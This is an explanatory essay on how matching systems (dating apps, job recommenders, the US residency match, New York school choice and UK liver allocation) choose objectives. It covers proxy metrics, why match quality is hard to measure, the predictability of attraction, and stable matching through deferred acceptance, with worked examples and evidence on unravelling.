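# Choosing objectives for AI systems that match people to people

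## How systems that match people work

Some systems pair people with one another or with scarce places or resources. They include dating apps, job sites, school admissions, the program that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, and waiting lists for donated organs. Economists call these settings matching markets. Unlike in an ordinary market, being willing and able to pay is not enough, because another person has to accept the match or a rule has to give the claimant priority. Software now does much of the sorting, and its designers have to choose its objective.

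Software that suggests people differs from the more familiar kind that suggests films, because a suggested person also has to be interested and available to respond. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, used a simulation to measure how ignoring this affects matches on a dating app. They simulated a market of 1,000 men and 1,000 women using predictions from CoupLink, a Japanese dating service, and gave each man 25 suggestions a day. When the software ranked women by how likely the man was to send a "like", each man sent an average of about 4.2 likes a day, of which 0.22 became mutual. When it ranked women by the chance of a mutual like, he sent about 3.5, of which 0.35 became mutual.

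Any number of subscribers can stream the same film on the same evening, but a hospital has a fixed number of training posts, and a donated liver goes to one patient, or to two if surgeons split it. One person's match therefore takes an option away from others, and advice that would help one applicant can fail when thousands receive it, a problem called congestion.

Success is also harder to measure when a system recommends people than when it recommends films. *Revisiting Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four users, each of whom receives one recommendation. Depending on who sees whom, the four recommendations produce four, three or two matches, because recommending two people to each other uses two recommendations for one match. Recall, a standard accuracy measure borrowed from film-style recommendation, is 0.5 in all three cases. Yang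 and colleagues conclude that the goal should be the total number of matched pairs, which is itself a choice of objective and treats every pair as equally good.

### Clearinghouses and recommenders

A clearinghouse is a central body that collects rankings or medical data and computes the assignment itself, so its formula largely determines who gets what, at least among the people who take part. A recommender selects which people or items to show each user and leaves the choice to them. The result depends on those choices, so a recommender's designers need some theory of how users behave before they can say what their formula will achieve.

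Matching systems also differ in who has preferences. In dating, hiring and medical residencies, both sides do. Hospitals and doctors, for example, each care whom they are matched with. Donated livers, and places at schools that admit by grades and lottery numbers, are allocated by priority, a rule-based ranking of claimants. Pupils still rank the schools they want, so school choice often has preferences on one side and priorities on the other. Patients waiting for a liver submit no ranking, though they and their surgeons can turn down an offer.

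A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing living donor but cannot safely receive that donor's kidney, usually because of blood group or antibodies. It pools these patient-donor pairs and looks for closed loops or chains of swaps in which each donor gives a kidney to a stranger and their own patient receives a compatible one from someone else.

### Four systems at work

CoupLink has had more than 1.5 million users. What goes in is whatever they entered at registration plus the logs of what they have done on the app since. From these the software makes four predictions for each possible pair: that the man will open the recommendation feature the next day, that he will like the woman if he sees her, that she will log in within a week, and that she will like him back. (Either sex can send the first like, but in practice men mostly do.) Multiplying the four gives what Sekiya and colleagues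 call the dating rate:

dating rate = P(he logs in) × P(he likes her) × P(she logs in) × P(she likes him back)

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the product is 0.008, or eight in a thousand. The app's existing system, with some adjustments, shows each man the women with the highest products, one at a time, and he likes or skips each one. If a woman he likes also likes him, the two can exchange messages. Sekiya and colleagues call this a "date", though it doesn't mean the two meet in person. One of the numbers CoupLink watches most closely is the probability that a user gets at least one date, because the company thinks getting none drives people away.

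A job recommender works in much the same way until someone has to apply. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments with France's public employment service, starting from two existing recommenders. One scored vacancies against job seekers' stated preferences, and the other used machine learning to predict who would get hired where. Both compute a score for each pairing of job seeker and vacancy and show the job seeker the top-scoring vacancies. The job seeker then decides whether a vacancy is worth the effort of applying and the risk of rejection, and the employer decides whom to hire. Used on its own, a score based on stated preferences may fill the list with jobs the person would love but won't get, while one based on predicted hires may fill it with jobs that are easy to get but not much wanted. Bied and colleagues report that designers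 of deployed systems typically optimise for clicks, applications or hires.

The classic clearinghouse is the one for medical residencies. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a private non-profit that dates from 1953, collects a ranked list of programmes from each applicant and a ranked list of applicants from each programme. NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* describes the procedure as "applicant-proposing". The computer tries to place an applicant in her first choice of programme. If that programme has not ranked her, or has filled its posts with people it ranked higher, the computer tries her second choice, and so on down her list. A placement is tentative because an applicant whom the programme ranked higher may later take the post, in which case the computer resumes the displaced applicant's list where it left off. NRMP's *How does the matching algorithm work?* explains that matches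 become final only after the computer has considered every applicant's list. Economists call this method deferred acceptance, and its appeal is that the result is stable, meaning that no applicant and programme would both rather have each other than what they got.

After the match, NRMP publishes mostly rates. According to the results NRMP (2026) announced in the spring, 48,050 applicants submitted lists and programmes offered 44,344 positions, of which the algorithm filled 41,482, or 93.5 percent. The match rate for first-year posts was also 93.5 percent among seniors at US schools that grant the MD degree, and 56.4 percent among graduates of foreign schools who are not US citizens. Eligible applicants without a post could then apply for the leftover positions during the same week. The annual report from NRMP (2026) gives an "overall fill rate" of 99 percent for the same match, which only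 makes sense if it counts posts filled after the algorithm had finished. Both figures are fair to report, but neither measures whether residents were matched to the right hospitals.

New York City's high school match also uses deferred acceptance, with priorities on the schools' side. Eighth-graders rank programmes from more than 900 options, and the popular ones take pupils with high grades and good lottery numbers. Since the 2024-25 cycle, the city has also told each applicant how likely an offer is from a given programme. "High" means at least a 99 percent chance and "Low" means less than 1 percent. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, added a recommender that gave some applicants a personal list of nearby, high-performing programmes where their chances were High. The school system cared most about the acceptance rate among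 pupils with a High rating, because a family that follows official advice and is then rejected is unlikely to trust the next piece of advice. The city made it a condition of the project that the recommendations must not undermine the odds it had quoted, and the team set a floor of 95 percent for that acceptance rate.

The British system matches donated livers to adults mainly by a calculated score, rather than by preference lists. About half of the country's donated livers come from people who died of a brain injury, and since 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, has offered these to patients across the whole UK. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, when a liver becomes available, a computer combines facts about the donor, such as age, blood group and medical conditions, with each patient's latest test results to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score.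 This is roughly the extra survival over five years that the liver would give that patient. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. Some groups have priority over patients who are ranked by score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) places "super-urgent" patients first for an adult donor's liver, followed by several rarer categories and then the ordinary list.

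When a liver is offered, the transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer, and its surgeon may refuse it after deciding that the organ is wrong for the patient or that waiting for a better one is worth the risk. Refusals are common enough to show in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which reports a median of two named-patient offers per donor and one patient who received 34. According to the same review, the service tracks what happens to patients on the waiting list. Among adults who joined the non-urgent list in 2023/24, 61 percent had a transplant within a year. In the yearly groups since the scheme began, between 6 and 12 percent died waiting or came off the list within a year because their condition had worsened. The service also tracks how many patients are alive ninety days and one year after surgery. The scheme is about to change. Manas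 (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* late that year that a committee had finished reviewing it and that implementation would come next.

### What the software predicts and what it should maximise

These systems use machine learning, in the broad sense of any model fitted to past cases, to make predictions. CoupLink makes its four predictions with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, and the company updates the models daily. A common measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen case where the event happened above one where it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sekiya and colleagues report 0.916 for whether the man logs in, 0.906 for whether he sends a like, 0.863 for whether the woman logs in and 0.800 for whether she likes him back. The lowest score is for predicting the other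 person's answer, which film recommendation systems don't have to do.

The French hiring model learned from past hires. New York's offer estimates depend on knowing how a programme would rank a given pupil, and they leave out some programmes, such as those that judge auditions or essays. The liver score is based on survival models, which NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated in October 2022. Unlike the others, the residency matching algorithm needs no forecast, because applicants and programmes make their own forecasts when they write their lists.

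Databases record likes, hires, offers and deaths, but they don't record match quality, which is how well a match turns out for the people in it compared with the other matches they could have had. So designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of match quality. Some operators are open about using one. Match Group, which owns Tinder, tracks what it calls Sparks, the number of users in a "six-way conversation" (its term for a sustained exchange of messages), and describes this as "a strong proxy for real connection". It also tracks Sparks Coverage, the share of users who get a Spark in a given period.

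Even two closely related proxies can disagree. Match Group's *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* reports that Sparks fell by 1 percent over the year while Sparks Coverage rose by 6 percent. Both could happen because Tinder's monthly users had fallen by 7 percent, so the smaller number of people having conversations made up a larger share of all users. Whether Tinder was getting better at matching people that month depends on which measure one uses. Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) also lists adjusted earnings and free cash flow among the main measures by which the company judges its business and pays its managers.

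Even with a perfect forecast of who will like whom, someone would still have to decide whether likes are worth maximising. The liver service had to make that kind of decision publicly. It could have prioritised the sickest patients, those likely to live longest after surgery, or those who stood to gain the most extra life, and it chose the last. The British Liver Trust points out that the three goals cannot be given equal weight, because each would favour a different patient. All three also depend on estimates of how long a patient will live, with a transplant or without one, and doctors can observe only one of those outcomes for any patient. Designers therefore also have to decide what a system should maximise when they cannot measure the outcome they want.

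## What a good match is and why it cannot be observed directly

A good match can mean at least three things. The simplest is that people got what they wanted, judged by their own ranking of the options. Most clearinghouses rely on this meaning, since they ask for ranked lists and take them at face value. A second meaning is that the match feels good to the person living in it (experienced welfare). A third is that it leads to a good later outcome that somebody else can record, such as whether a couple is still together, how long a worker keeps a job, how much a pupil learns or how many years a transplant patient lives.

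Under any of these definitions, a doctor who is unhappy at her hospital is still well matched if she would have been unhappier at every other hospital willing to take her.

The three meanings can imply three different matches for the same person. Suppose a girl in New York can get into three schools. She ranks Adams first because she thinks its reputation will help her later. She would be happiest at Baker, because it is a short walk from home and her friends are going there. She would learn most at Clark, whose teachers are unusually good with pupils who struggle in maths, as she does. An algorithm that satisfies preferences sends her to Adams, one that maximises welfare sends her to Baker, and one that maximises learning sends her to Clark. More data about her wouldn't settle which algorithm is right, because she might know all of this and still want Adams.

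In dating and hiring, the two people matched may also disagree about how good the match is. An employer can be delighted with an employee who is eager to leave, so rating the match with a single number requires deciding how much weight to give each person's view.

### Four obstacles to measuring match quality

Whether a match satisfied people's preferences is difficult to observe even when a clearinghouse holds everyone's list, because a list records what people expected to like before they had tried it. Four separate obstacles make it hard to find out how the match turned out.

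Otani (2026), in *Happy Birthday?*, points out that data from dating platforms typically end near first contact, while marriage registries begin at the wedding, so researchers rarely see what happens in between. Otani had access to more complete data from IBJ, a Japanese marriage platform with human consultants, whose services produced engagements equal to about 3.4 percent of the country's marriages in 2024. IBJ records each pair's progress from the first request to meet, through casual and then exclusive dating, to an accepted proposal. Its data show that early and late measures can move in opposite directions, so a designer who looks only at requests can miss a fall in engagements. When a woman in her thirties had a birthday and the site raised her displayed age by a year, the number of men asking to meet her usually held steady or rose a little. Yet at nine of the ten ages from 31 to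 40, fewer of those requests ended in an engagement, with a fall of about 22 percent at 35.

The outcome is also private. A dating app can log that two people exchanged phone numbers, but it usually has no data on what happens afterward, and a user who deletes the app may have fallen in love or given up. IBJ partly solves this by contract. Members face sanctions if they leave without filing the proper notice of engagement and marry someone they met on the platform. This gives IBJ a reliable record of engagements, but not of whether the marriages are happy.

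Then there is the problem that each person lives through only the match that was made. What would have happened to them under a different match is a counterfactual outcome. If Y(A) is how well things go for a doctor at hospital A, and Y(B) is how well they would have gone at hospital B, the quality of her match with A compared with B is

Y(A) − Y(B)

and no database contains both terms for the same doctor at the same point in her life. Waiting longer or sending her a survey doesn't help. She may move to hospital B later, but by then she is older and has A's training behind her.

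Researchers therefore have to compare different people. The fourth obstacle is that the matches that exist are not a random sample of the possible ones. A school may have excellent results because it teaches well or because it enrols pupils who would have done well anywhere. *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, 2017) tested how misleading such results can be in New York, using cases where a lottery had decided who got a place. Schools' raw average results were a poor guide to how attending them affected a pupil. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds brought the estimates much closer to the truth.

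Some pairs leave no data. On IBJ, members set the range of ages they will consider, and Otani calculates that there are about a third more active members than members whose range includes a given person's age. A recommender narrows the data further, because it learns mostly from pairs it has shown.

### The gap between target and aim

Designers therefore train their models on proxies. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call this a "target-construct mismatch", a gap between what a model predicts (the target) and what its designers want to know (the construct). Their example is the British liver score, which counts survival only up to five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

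This gap is separate from prediction error, so better prediction doesn't close it. Suppose a warehouse hires 30 of every 100 applicants and still employs 3 of them a year later, while a clinic hires 10 of every 100 and still employs 8. A job recommender that predicts hires perfectly will rank the warehouse first, but the clinic is the better suggestion if the aim is lasting employment. No amount of extra hiring data can show this, and neither can the usual accuracy statistics, because they compare a model's predictions with its target. CoupLink's high score, for example, measures only how well it predicts a man's likes.

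Narayanan and colleagues add that people who scrutinise an algorithm tend to pay too much attention to its inputs and too little to what it predicts. Public material about the liver score emphasises its inputs, 28 facts about the donor and patient, but whether the score treats patients fairly often depends more on what it predicts from them.

### How predictable attraction is

These obstacles would matter less if we could predict a good match from what people disclose beforehand, as some dating companies have said they can. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested this on two groups of undergraduates, 163 in 2005 and 187 in 2007. The students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, traits and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each went on about twelve four-minute speed-dates. After every date, they rated on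 a nine-point scale how much they liked the other person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes to them.

A high rating can have several causes. Some people like almost everyone they meet, and some people are liked by almost everyone. To isolate attraction that is specific to a pair, Joel and colleagues subtracted both tendencies:

pair-specific desire = rating − overall average − rater's general tendency − partner's general desirability

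Say the average rating across the event is 5. Anna is choosy and gives her dates 1 point less than average. Ben is popular and gets 2 points more, so we would expect her to give him a 6. If she gives him an 8, the extra 2 points are specific to the two of them.

This pair-specific part was the largest, at about 35 percent of the variation in ratings. How desirable people were in general accounted for about a quarter, and how much they tended to like others accounted for 12 to 14 percent. Customers of a matchmaking service also think they are paying for the pair-specific part.

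Joel and colleagues then tried to predict each part from the questionnaires, which provided more than a hundred measures per person. They used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees and can detect combinations of traits that researchers did not specify in advance. The models explained 5 to 18 percent of the variation in how much people liked others, 18 to 27 percent of the variation in how much others liked them, and −4.6 to 1.3 percent of the variation in pair-specific desire. A negative figure means that the model did worse than guessing the average for every pair.

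The method itself seems to have been adequate. When the researchers simulated daters whose attraction depended on combinations of traits, random forests found the pattern. They also explained 16 to 29 percent of pair-specific desire when given the students' impressions from just after the date, although the best predictor among those impressions was a feeling of "chemistry", and asking about chemistry is close to asking about desire itself.

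The students in the study were about the same age and alike in ways that strangers on an app are not, so the study had little chance of detecting any effect of matching on age, class or religion. Attraction might also depend on many tiny effects that would take thousands of participants to detect. The study also covered only four-minute meetings, so it didn't measure how well two people would get on in a relationship.

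This is consistent with CoupLink's success at forecasting likes. A model could forecast likes well by learning which men send many and which women receive many, without learning anything about who suits whom. But a recommender built on general desirability has the drawback of sending everyone towards the same people.

A much larger study did find that fit between two people matters slightly. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries about their ideal partner and how they felt towards actual ones. Across all 35 traits together, a partner one standard deviation closer to someone's ideal received an evaluation 0.19 standard deviations higher. Part of this effect arises because most people want similar things, so a partner with widely admired traits will fit almost anybody's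 ideal. After adjusting for that, the effect was 0.11, or very roughly 1 percent of the variation in how people evaluate partners. Random forests trained on about a thousand speed-dates could well miss an effect of that size. For single traits, the average effect was 0.04.

### Whether anyone can forecast a lasting relationship

Perhaps a matchmaker should ignore initial attraction and try to predict how couples will get on in the long run. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on this. It pooled 43 studies from 29 laboratories, which covered 11,196 couples and followed them for 14 months on average, and used random forests to predict how satisfied each partner was.

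People's views of their own relationship explained 45 percent of the variation in satisfaction at the start of a study and 18 percent at the end. The most useful questions included how committed they believed their partner to be, how much they appreciated the partner and how often the two fought. A matching service can't ask those questions because the people it matches are not yet in a relationship with each other.

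A matchmaker can ask people about their personal traits. People's own traits, including depression and anxiety about closeness, explained 19 percent of the variation in their satisfaction at the start of the study. Adding their partner's traits raised that to only 21 percent, which is discouraging because a matchmaker can only choose the partner. Changes in satisfaction over time were even harder to predict, and no set of measures explained more than 5 percent of the variation in them.

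These figures may understate what good matching could do. Everyone in the data was already in a couple, so the data leave out pairs who never got past a first date or who split up before they could be studied. If the worst-suited pairs had already dropped out, the remaining couples may have differed too little in how well they were matched for the effect to show. Settling the question would require questioning people before they meet and following them into their relationships. Joel and colleagues wrote in the speed-dating paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this.

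### When a score changes what it predicts

Showing users a forecast creates another problem, because they may act on it and so make it come true. The dating site OkCupid tested for this by giving some users false forecasts.

OkCupid gave each pair of users a "match percentage". Users answered questions, said what answers they wanted from a partner, and marked how much each question mattered, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory" (Malysz 2016, *OKCupid*). One person's satisfaction with another was the share of those points that the other's answers earned. The site multiplied the two satisfaction scores and took the square root to get the match percentage. If Ben's answers earn 90 percent of Anna's points and hers earn 40 percent of his, they are a 60 percent match.

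*We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), a post on OkCupid's blog, reported that the site's match percentage correlated with successful messages, longer conversations and exchanges of contact details. But the company suspected that the percentage might work only because users believed in it. So it told pairs with a true figure of 30 percent that they were a 90 percent match. In a further test, described in Pacific Standard's *Can You Make Two People Like Each Other Just By Telling Them*, it showed pairs with true figures of 30, 60 or 90 percent one of those three figures at random. OkCupid counted four messages as a real conversation.

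According to Malysz, about 10 percent of first messages led to a conversation when the site correctly labelled a pair as a 30 percent match, and 17 percent did when it labelled such a pair as a 90 percent match. For true 90 percent matches labelled as 30, the figure was 16 percent, according to Refinery29 (2014). So the false label added about 7 percentage points for badly matched pairs, and real compatibility added about 6 when the label was bad. Pairs correctly labelled as good matches had the highest rate. Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility works as well as the truth. That is a fair conclusion, but the same numbers also suggest that the score contained real information, since well-matched users talked more even when the site labelled them a bad match.

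Four messages is a low threshold for success, and people who trust the site might keep writing to someone they don't much like. But the test does show that a correlation between a displayed score and later success can't be used to measure the score's accuracy, because part of the correlation comes from displaying the score.

### Whether people choose what turns out well

If outsiders can't forecast a good match, a system could rely on people's own choices instead. How well that works depends on whether people choose what turns out well for them, and they don't always know what they respond to. Eastwick and colleagues compared how much participants said a trait mattered with how strongly it predicted their feelings about actual partners. Both men and women cared more about looks than they said, especially women. Men also cared more about earning potential than they said, while women cared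 less. Designers of a system that aims to satisfy preferences therefore have to decide whether it should follow what people say they want or how they behave.

Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues studied whether school choices track measured outcomes, using the ranked lists of more than 250,000 applicants to New York's high schools in the mid-2000s and their later test scores, graduation and college records. Most applicants listed fewer than the twelve programmes allowed, and the city's procedure gave them no reason to misstate their preferences. The researchers split each school's average results into peer quality, the part due to the pupils who enrol, and effectiveness, the part due to what the school does for them.

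Parents strongly favoured peer quality. A school one standard deviation higher on it was 0.42 standard deviations more popular. A school one standard deviation more effective was also 0.24 standard deviations more popular, but only because the more effective schools tended to have stronger pupils. Among schools with similar pupils, parents showed no preference for the more effective ones, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.06. Parents also did not seek out schools that were especially good for children like their own. The pattern was much the same for graduation and college attendance, and Harris and Larsen (2019) cite two other studies in which parents did not prefer schools that added more to test scores.

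Pupils seem to learn much less than they could because of how their parents rank schools. If parents had ranked schools by effectiveness alone, the average effect of a first-choice school on maths scores would have been 0.43 standard deviations instead of 0.07. When the estimate also includes how well each school suited the particular child, the average pupil gave up more than half a standard deviation. However, these figures assume that only one child changes school at a time. If every family switched, the mix of pupils in each school would change, and the schools' effects might change too.

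Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues point out that these parents are not necessarily choosing badly. Parents may value safety, a short journey or a particular set of classmates for their own sake, and a maths score measures none of these. The parents in the study did prefer schools with fewer violent incidents. Test scores are also a proxy for what a school does for a child, and an official who overrode families' rankings to raise scores could make many children worse off in ways that no one was recording.

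This reply works well for parents who know that a school teaches poorly and want it anyway, but less well for parents who take able classmates as a sign of good teaching. That is a sensible guess without better information, and the city's school reports in those years gave pass rates but no measure of how much pupils' scores had grown. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of parent from their lists alone. They could give some families, chosen at random, a measure of school effectiveness and see whether their rankings change.

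Unlike a wish for good teaching, a wish for able classmates can't be satisfied for every family in a city, even if families are fully informed, because the number of high-scoring pupils is limited. When families choose schools for the classmates, a school can become more popular more effectively by selecting its pupils more carefully than by teaching them better.

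## Stable matching as an objective

If designers can't measure how good a match is, they can ask the easier question of whether any two people would leave their assigned partners for each other. A blocking pair is two people who each prefer the other to the partner the system gave them. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and gives nobody an unacceptable partner, meaning one they like less than having no partner.

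A stable matching can still leave many people disappointed. A doctor at Lakeside may wish she worked at City, but if City prefers every doctor it already has, she can't move and the matching is stable. If City would rather have her than one of its own doctors, she and City can ignore the clearinghouse and make a private deal.

The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the idea of stable matching in 1962, along with deferred acceptance, the procedure that the residency match and New York's high schools now use. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) reviews the theory that followed and its use in real markets.

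### Deferred acceptance step by step

Suppose four doctors want jobs at three hospitals, which have one post each. Everyone would rather have any match than none.

| | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| Priya | City, Lakeside, Mercy |
| Tom | Lakeside, City, Mercy |
| Lena | City, Mercy, Lakeside |
| Omar | Mercy, City, Lakeside |
| City | Tom, Priya, Lena, Omar |
| Lakeside | Priya, Tom, Lena, Omar |
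| Mercy | Lena, Omar, Priya, Tom |

If the doctors do the proposing, it goes like this:

1. Each doctor applies to their first choice. City hears from Priya and Lena, holds Priya and rejects Lena. Lakeside holds Tom, and Mercy holds Omar.
2. Lena applies to Mercy, which prefers her to Omar. It holds her and rejects him.
3. Omar applies to City, which prefers Priya and rejects him.
4. Omar applies to Lakeside, which prefers Tom and rejects him. Omar has nowhere left to apply, so the procedure stops and the hospitals hire the doctors they are holding.

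Priya gets City, Tom gets Lakeside, Lena gets Mercy and Omar gets no job. If Mercy had permanently accepted Omar in the first step, Lena would have had no job, and she and Mercy would have been a blocking pair.

### What the theorems guarantee

Gale and Shapley proved that this procedure produces a stable matching from any set of lists. The procedure has to stop, because no doctor applies to the same hospital twice. The result is stable because a doctor who prefers another hospital to her own must have applied there earlier, and that hospital must have turned her down for someone it liked better. A hospital replaces a doctor only with one it prefers, so it also prefers the doctor it ended with to her.

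The proof that a stable matching always exists requires two separate sides. Roth repeats Gale and Shapley's example of four people who must share two double rooms. The first person likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three rank the fourth person last. Whoever rooms with the fourth person is the first choice of one of the other two, and they would both rather room together, so no arrangement is stable. An app that matches friends, or gay men, draws both partners from one pool, so it may not have a stable matching.

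The result also depends on who proposes. If the hospitals in the example make the offers, City asks Tom, Lakeside asks Priya, Mercy asks Lena, and all three accept. This matching is stable too, since every hospital has its first choice, but Priya and Tom have swapped jobs and each has their second choice. These are the only two stable matchings for these lists. In general, as long as nobody is indifferent between two options, everyone on the proposing side gets the best partner they could have in any stable matching.

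The proof is by contradiction. A hospital is "possible" for a doctor if some stable matching puts her there. Suppose that at some point a doctor is rejected by a hospital that is possible for her, and consider the first time this happens. City Hospital rejects Ruth in favour of Sam, although some stable matching gives Ruth to City. No hospital that is possible for Sam has rejected him yet, and he applies in order of preference, so he prefers City to every other hospital that is possible for him. In the stable matching that gives Ruth to City, Sam must therefore be at a hospital he likes less than City, or at none. City prefers Sam to Ruth, so Sam and City are a blocking pair, which contradicts the assumption that the matching is stable.

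The best stable matching for one side is the worst for the other, and the gap can be wide. Weinberg and Zou (2016), in *Signal to noise in matching markets*, cite earlier results for markets where preferences are random and everyone ranks everyone. With 1,000 people on each side, those results imply that proposers get roughly their 7th choice on average, while the people they propose to get roughly their 145th. But Weinberg and Zou prove that in their model, where each student applies to only a few universities, all stable matchings are nearly identical once the market is large. Which side proposes may therefore matter less in practice than the conflict between the two sides suggests.

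Omar went without a job in both stable matchings because the same people go unmatched in every stable matching. To see why, compare the doctors' best stable matching with any other. Every doctor likes the first matching at least as much as the second, so every doctor who has a job in the second also has one in the first. The first matching is also the hospitals' worst, so every hospital that fills its post in the first also fills it in the second. Since each matching has as many employed doctors as filled posts, the same doctors and the same hospitals must find partners in both.

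So a clearinghouse can't help Omar, or a rural hospital with an empty post, by switching to a different stable algorithm. It would have to change the lists, add posts or give up stability.

These results mostly carry over to hospitals with several posts if each hospital judges doctors individually rather than as a team. One can then treat a hospital with ten posts as ten hospitals with one post each and the same ranking of doctors.

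### Stability against the highest total

A designer who can measure the quality of matches might prefer to maximise their total quality. Suppose software scores every possible pair, and both members of a pair care only about that score.

| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 |

Pairing A with Y and B with X gives the highest total, 17. But A prefers X to Y (10 against 8) and X prefers A to B (10 against 9), so they would both leave their partners for each other. B and Y would then be paired, and the total would fall to 11. This second matching is the only stable one. Under it, A gains two points and X gains one, while B loses eight and Y loses seven.

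*Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis, 2025) builds on a measure called subset instability, the smallest total subsidy that would stop anyone from wanting to leave. For the 17-point matching, that subsidy is one point, given to X, who would then gain nothing by moving to A. A designer who could offer X a small perk, or make leaving slightly inconvenient, might well be able to keep the better total.

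The conflict disappears if partners can freely pay each other, as Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik showed in 1972. Treat the scores as money that each pair earns and divides. If A takes 6 of the 8 that A and Y earn, and X takes 5 of the 9 that B and X earn, A and X have 11 between them. They would earn only 10 as a pair, so they stay with their current partners. Employers and workers can do some of this through wages, but a popular school can't accept money from a pupil's family to admit her, and a dating app can't expect its users to pay each other.

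Stability can even make the proposing side worse off than it needs to be. Roth gives an example with three men and three women in which two of the men could swap partners and both get their first choice, while the third man kept his partner. The swap is unstable only because the third man and one of the women would then prefer each other to their partners. If her preferences are real, that is a good reason to rule out the swap. But suppose the men are pupils, the women are schools, and the school's "preference" is a rule that favours pupils who live nearby. Then two pupils give up their first choices so that a third has no grounds for complaint, even though the third gets the same school either way.

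### The case for stability

Aiming for stability doesn't require measuring match quality. Deferred acceptance uses only the order of each list, so nobody has to compare B's eight points with A's two. The total of 17 is worth pursuing only if someone can produce the scores and show that a point means the same for everyone.

Stability also uses information that the designer doesn't have. A doctor who ranks hospitals has usually visited them, and she knows where her partner works and which specialty she could stand for thirty years. The hospitals have interviewed her. This argument depends on how much both sides know, and their rankings can leave out something important. Among schools with similar pupils, for example, New York parents didn't favour the more effective ones.

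The practical argument for stable matching is that participants abandon unstable systems. If they expect the clearinghouse to give them a bad match, they have a reason to arrange their own beforehand. As more of them do so, the others have to move early too, before the good partners are taken. Economists call this unravelling, and it is wasteful because people who commit early know less about each other.

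### Testing whether unstable systems unravel

American hospitals competed for new doctors by hiring them earlier and earlier, and by 1945 they commonly appointed students almost two years before graduation. That year the medical schools agreed to withhold information about students until a set date. According to Roth, this controlled the timing, but hospitals then found that by the time their first candidate had turned them down, their next had often taken another job. They began to demand immediate answers, and in the resulting scramble people missed agreements they could have made and broke ones they had made.

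The medical associations responded by setting up the clearinghouse that became the NRMP. Its organisers first proposed an unstable algorithm, but replaced it at the last minute. The replacement, first used in 1952, was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing, as Roth first proved in 1984. A timeline from ABFER, an Asian research network for economists, puts orderly participation at 95 percent from the 1950s into the 1970s. Participation then fell, particularly among married couples, who returned after the NRMP changed its algorithm to accommodate them. This fits the theory, since a couple who want two jobs in one city may reject a result that would be stable if they were single. But the unstable algorithm was never used, so the American history can't show that an unstable clearinghouse would have failed.

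Britain provides a better comparison, which Roth published in 1991 and *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (Kagel and Roth, 2000) summarises. By the late 1960s, British hospitals were hiring students a year and a half before graduation. A Royal Commission recommended clearinghouses, and regions invented different algorithms for them because nobody yet knew that the algorithm mattered.

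Newcastle and Birmingham multiplied the student's ranking of the hospital by the hospital's ranking of the student, and filled posts starting with the lowest product. This can produce an unstable match, although it sounds fair. Suppose a hospital's second choice also ranks it second, for a product of 4, while its third choice ranks it first, for a product of 3. The third choice gets the post. If the second choice then ends up somewhere she likes less, she and the hospital are a blocking pair. They could have avoided this by agreeing in advance to rank each other first, because pairs with a product of 1 are matched before all others.

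People seem to have done that. By the time Newcastle abandoned its scheme in 1981, 80 percent of the lists from both students and hospitals named only one choice, and that choice was mutual. Birmingham's scheme and an early one in Edinburgh, which also matched by priorities, failed too, even though participation in these clearinghouses was compulsory. Edinburgh switched to a stable algorithm in 1969, Cardiff adopted one around 1971, and both were still in use when Kagel and Roth wrote.

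A handful of regions can differ in many ways besides their algorithms, so Kagel and Roth repeated the comparison in a laboratory. Each market had six firms and six workers, half of them high-productivity and half low. A high-productivity partner was worth about $15 and a low-productivity one about $5. Players could match early, which cost each partner $1 or $2, or wait for the final period. Firms could make only one offer per period, so waiting was risky. After ten markets, a clearinghouse took over the final period. It used Newcastle's algorithm in three sessions and deferred acceptance in three others, with identical instructions.

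Before the clearinghouse opened, the cost of early matching rose from $5.46 to $7.74 per market. In the last five markets with a clearinghouse, it averaged $6.14 under Newcastle's algorithm and $1.74 under deferred acceptance. Players had no theory to guide them, but they could see the results. Newcastle's algorithm left 14 percent of high-productivity players with low-productivity partners, compared with about 3 percent under deferred acceptance. Where the clearinghouse worked well, workers learned to refuse early offers before firms stopped making them.

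This is good evidence that the algorithm alone can make the difference, but it doesn't always. When Kagel and Roth made a match between two high-productivity players worth $5 less, so that they lost less money from a bad match, the players made far fewer early matches under both algorithms, and the results under the two no longer diverged later. Outside the laboratory, Roth found that some unstable British schemes survived. Some stable schemes have also failed, including those that Vancouver's law firms left in 1995 and American periodontists left in 1997.

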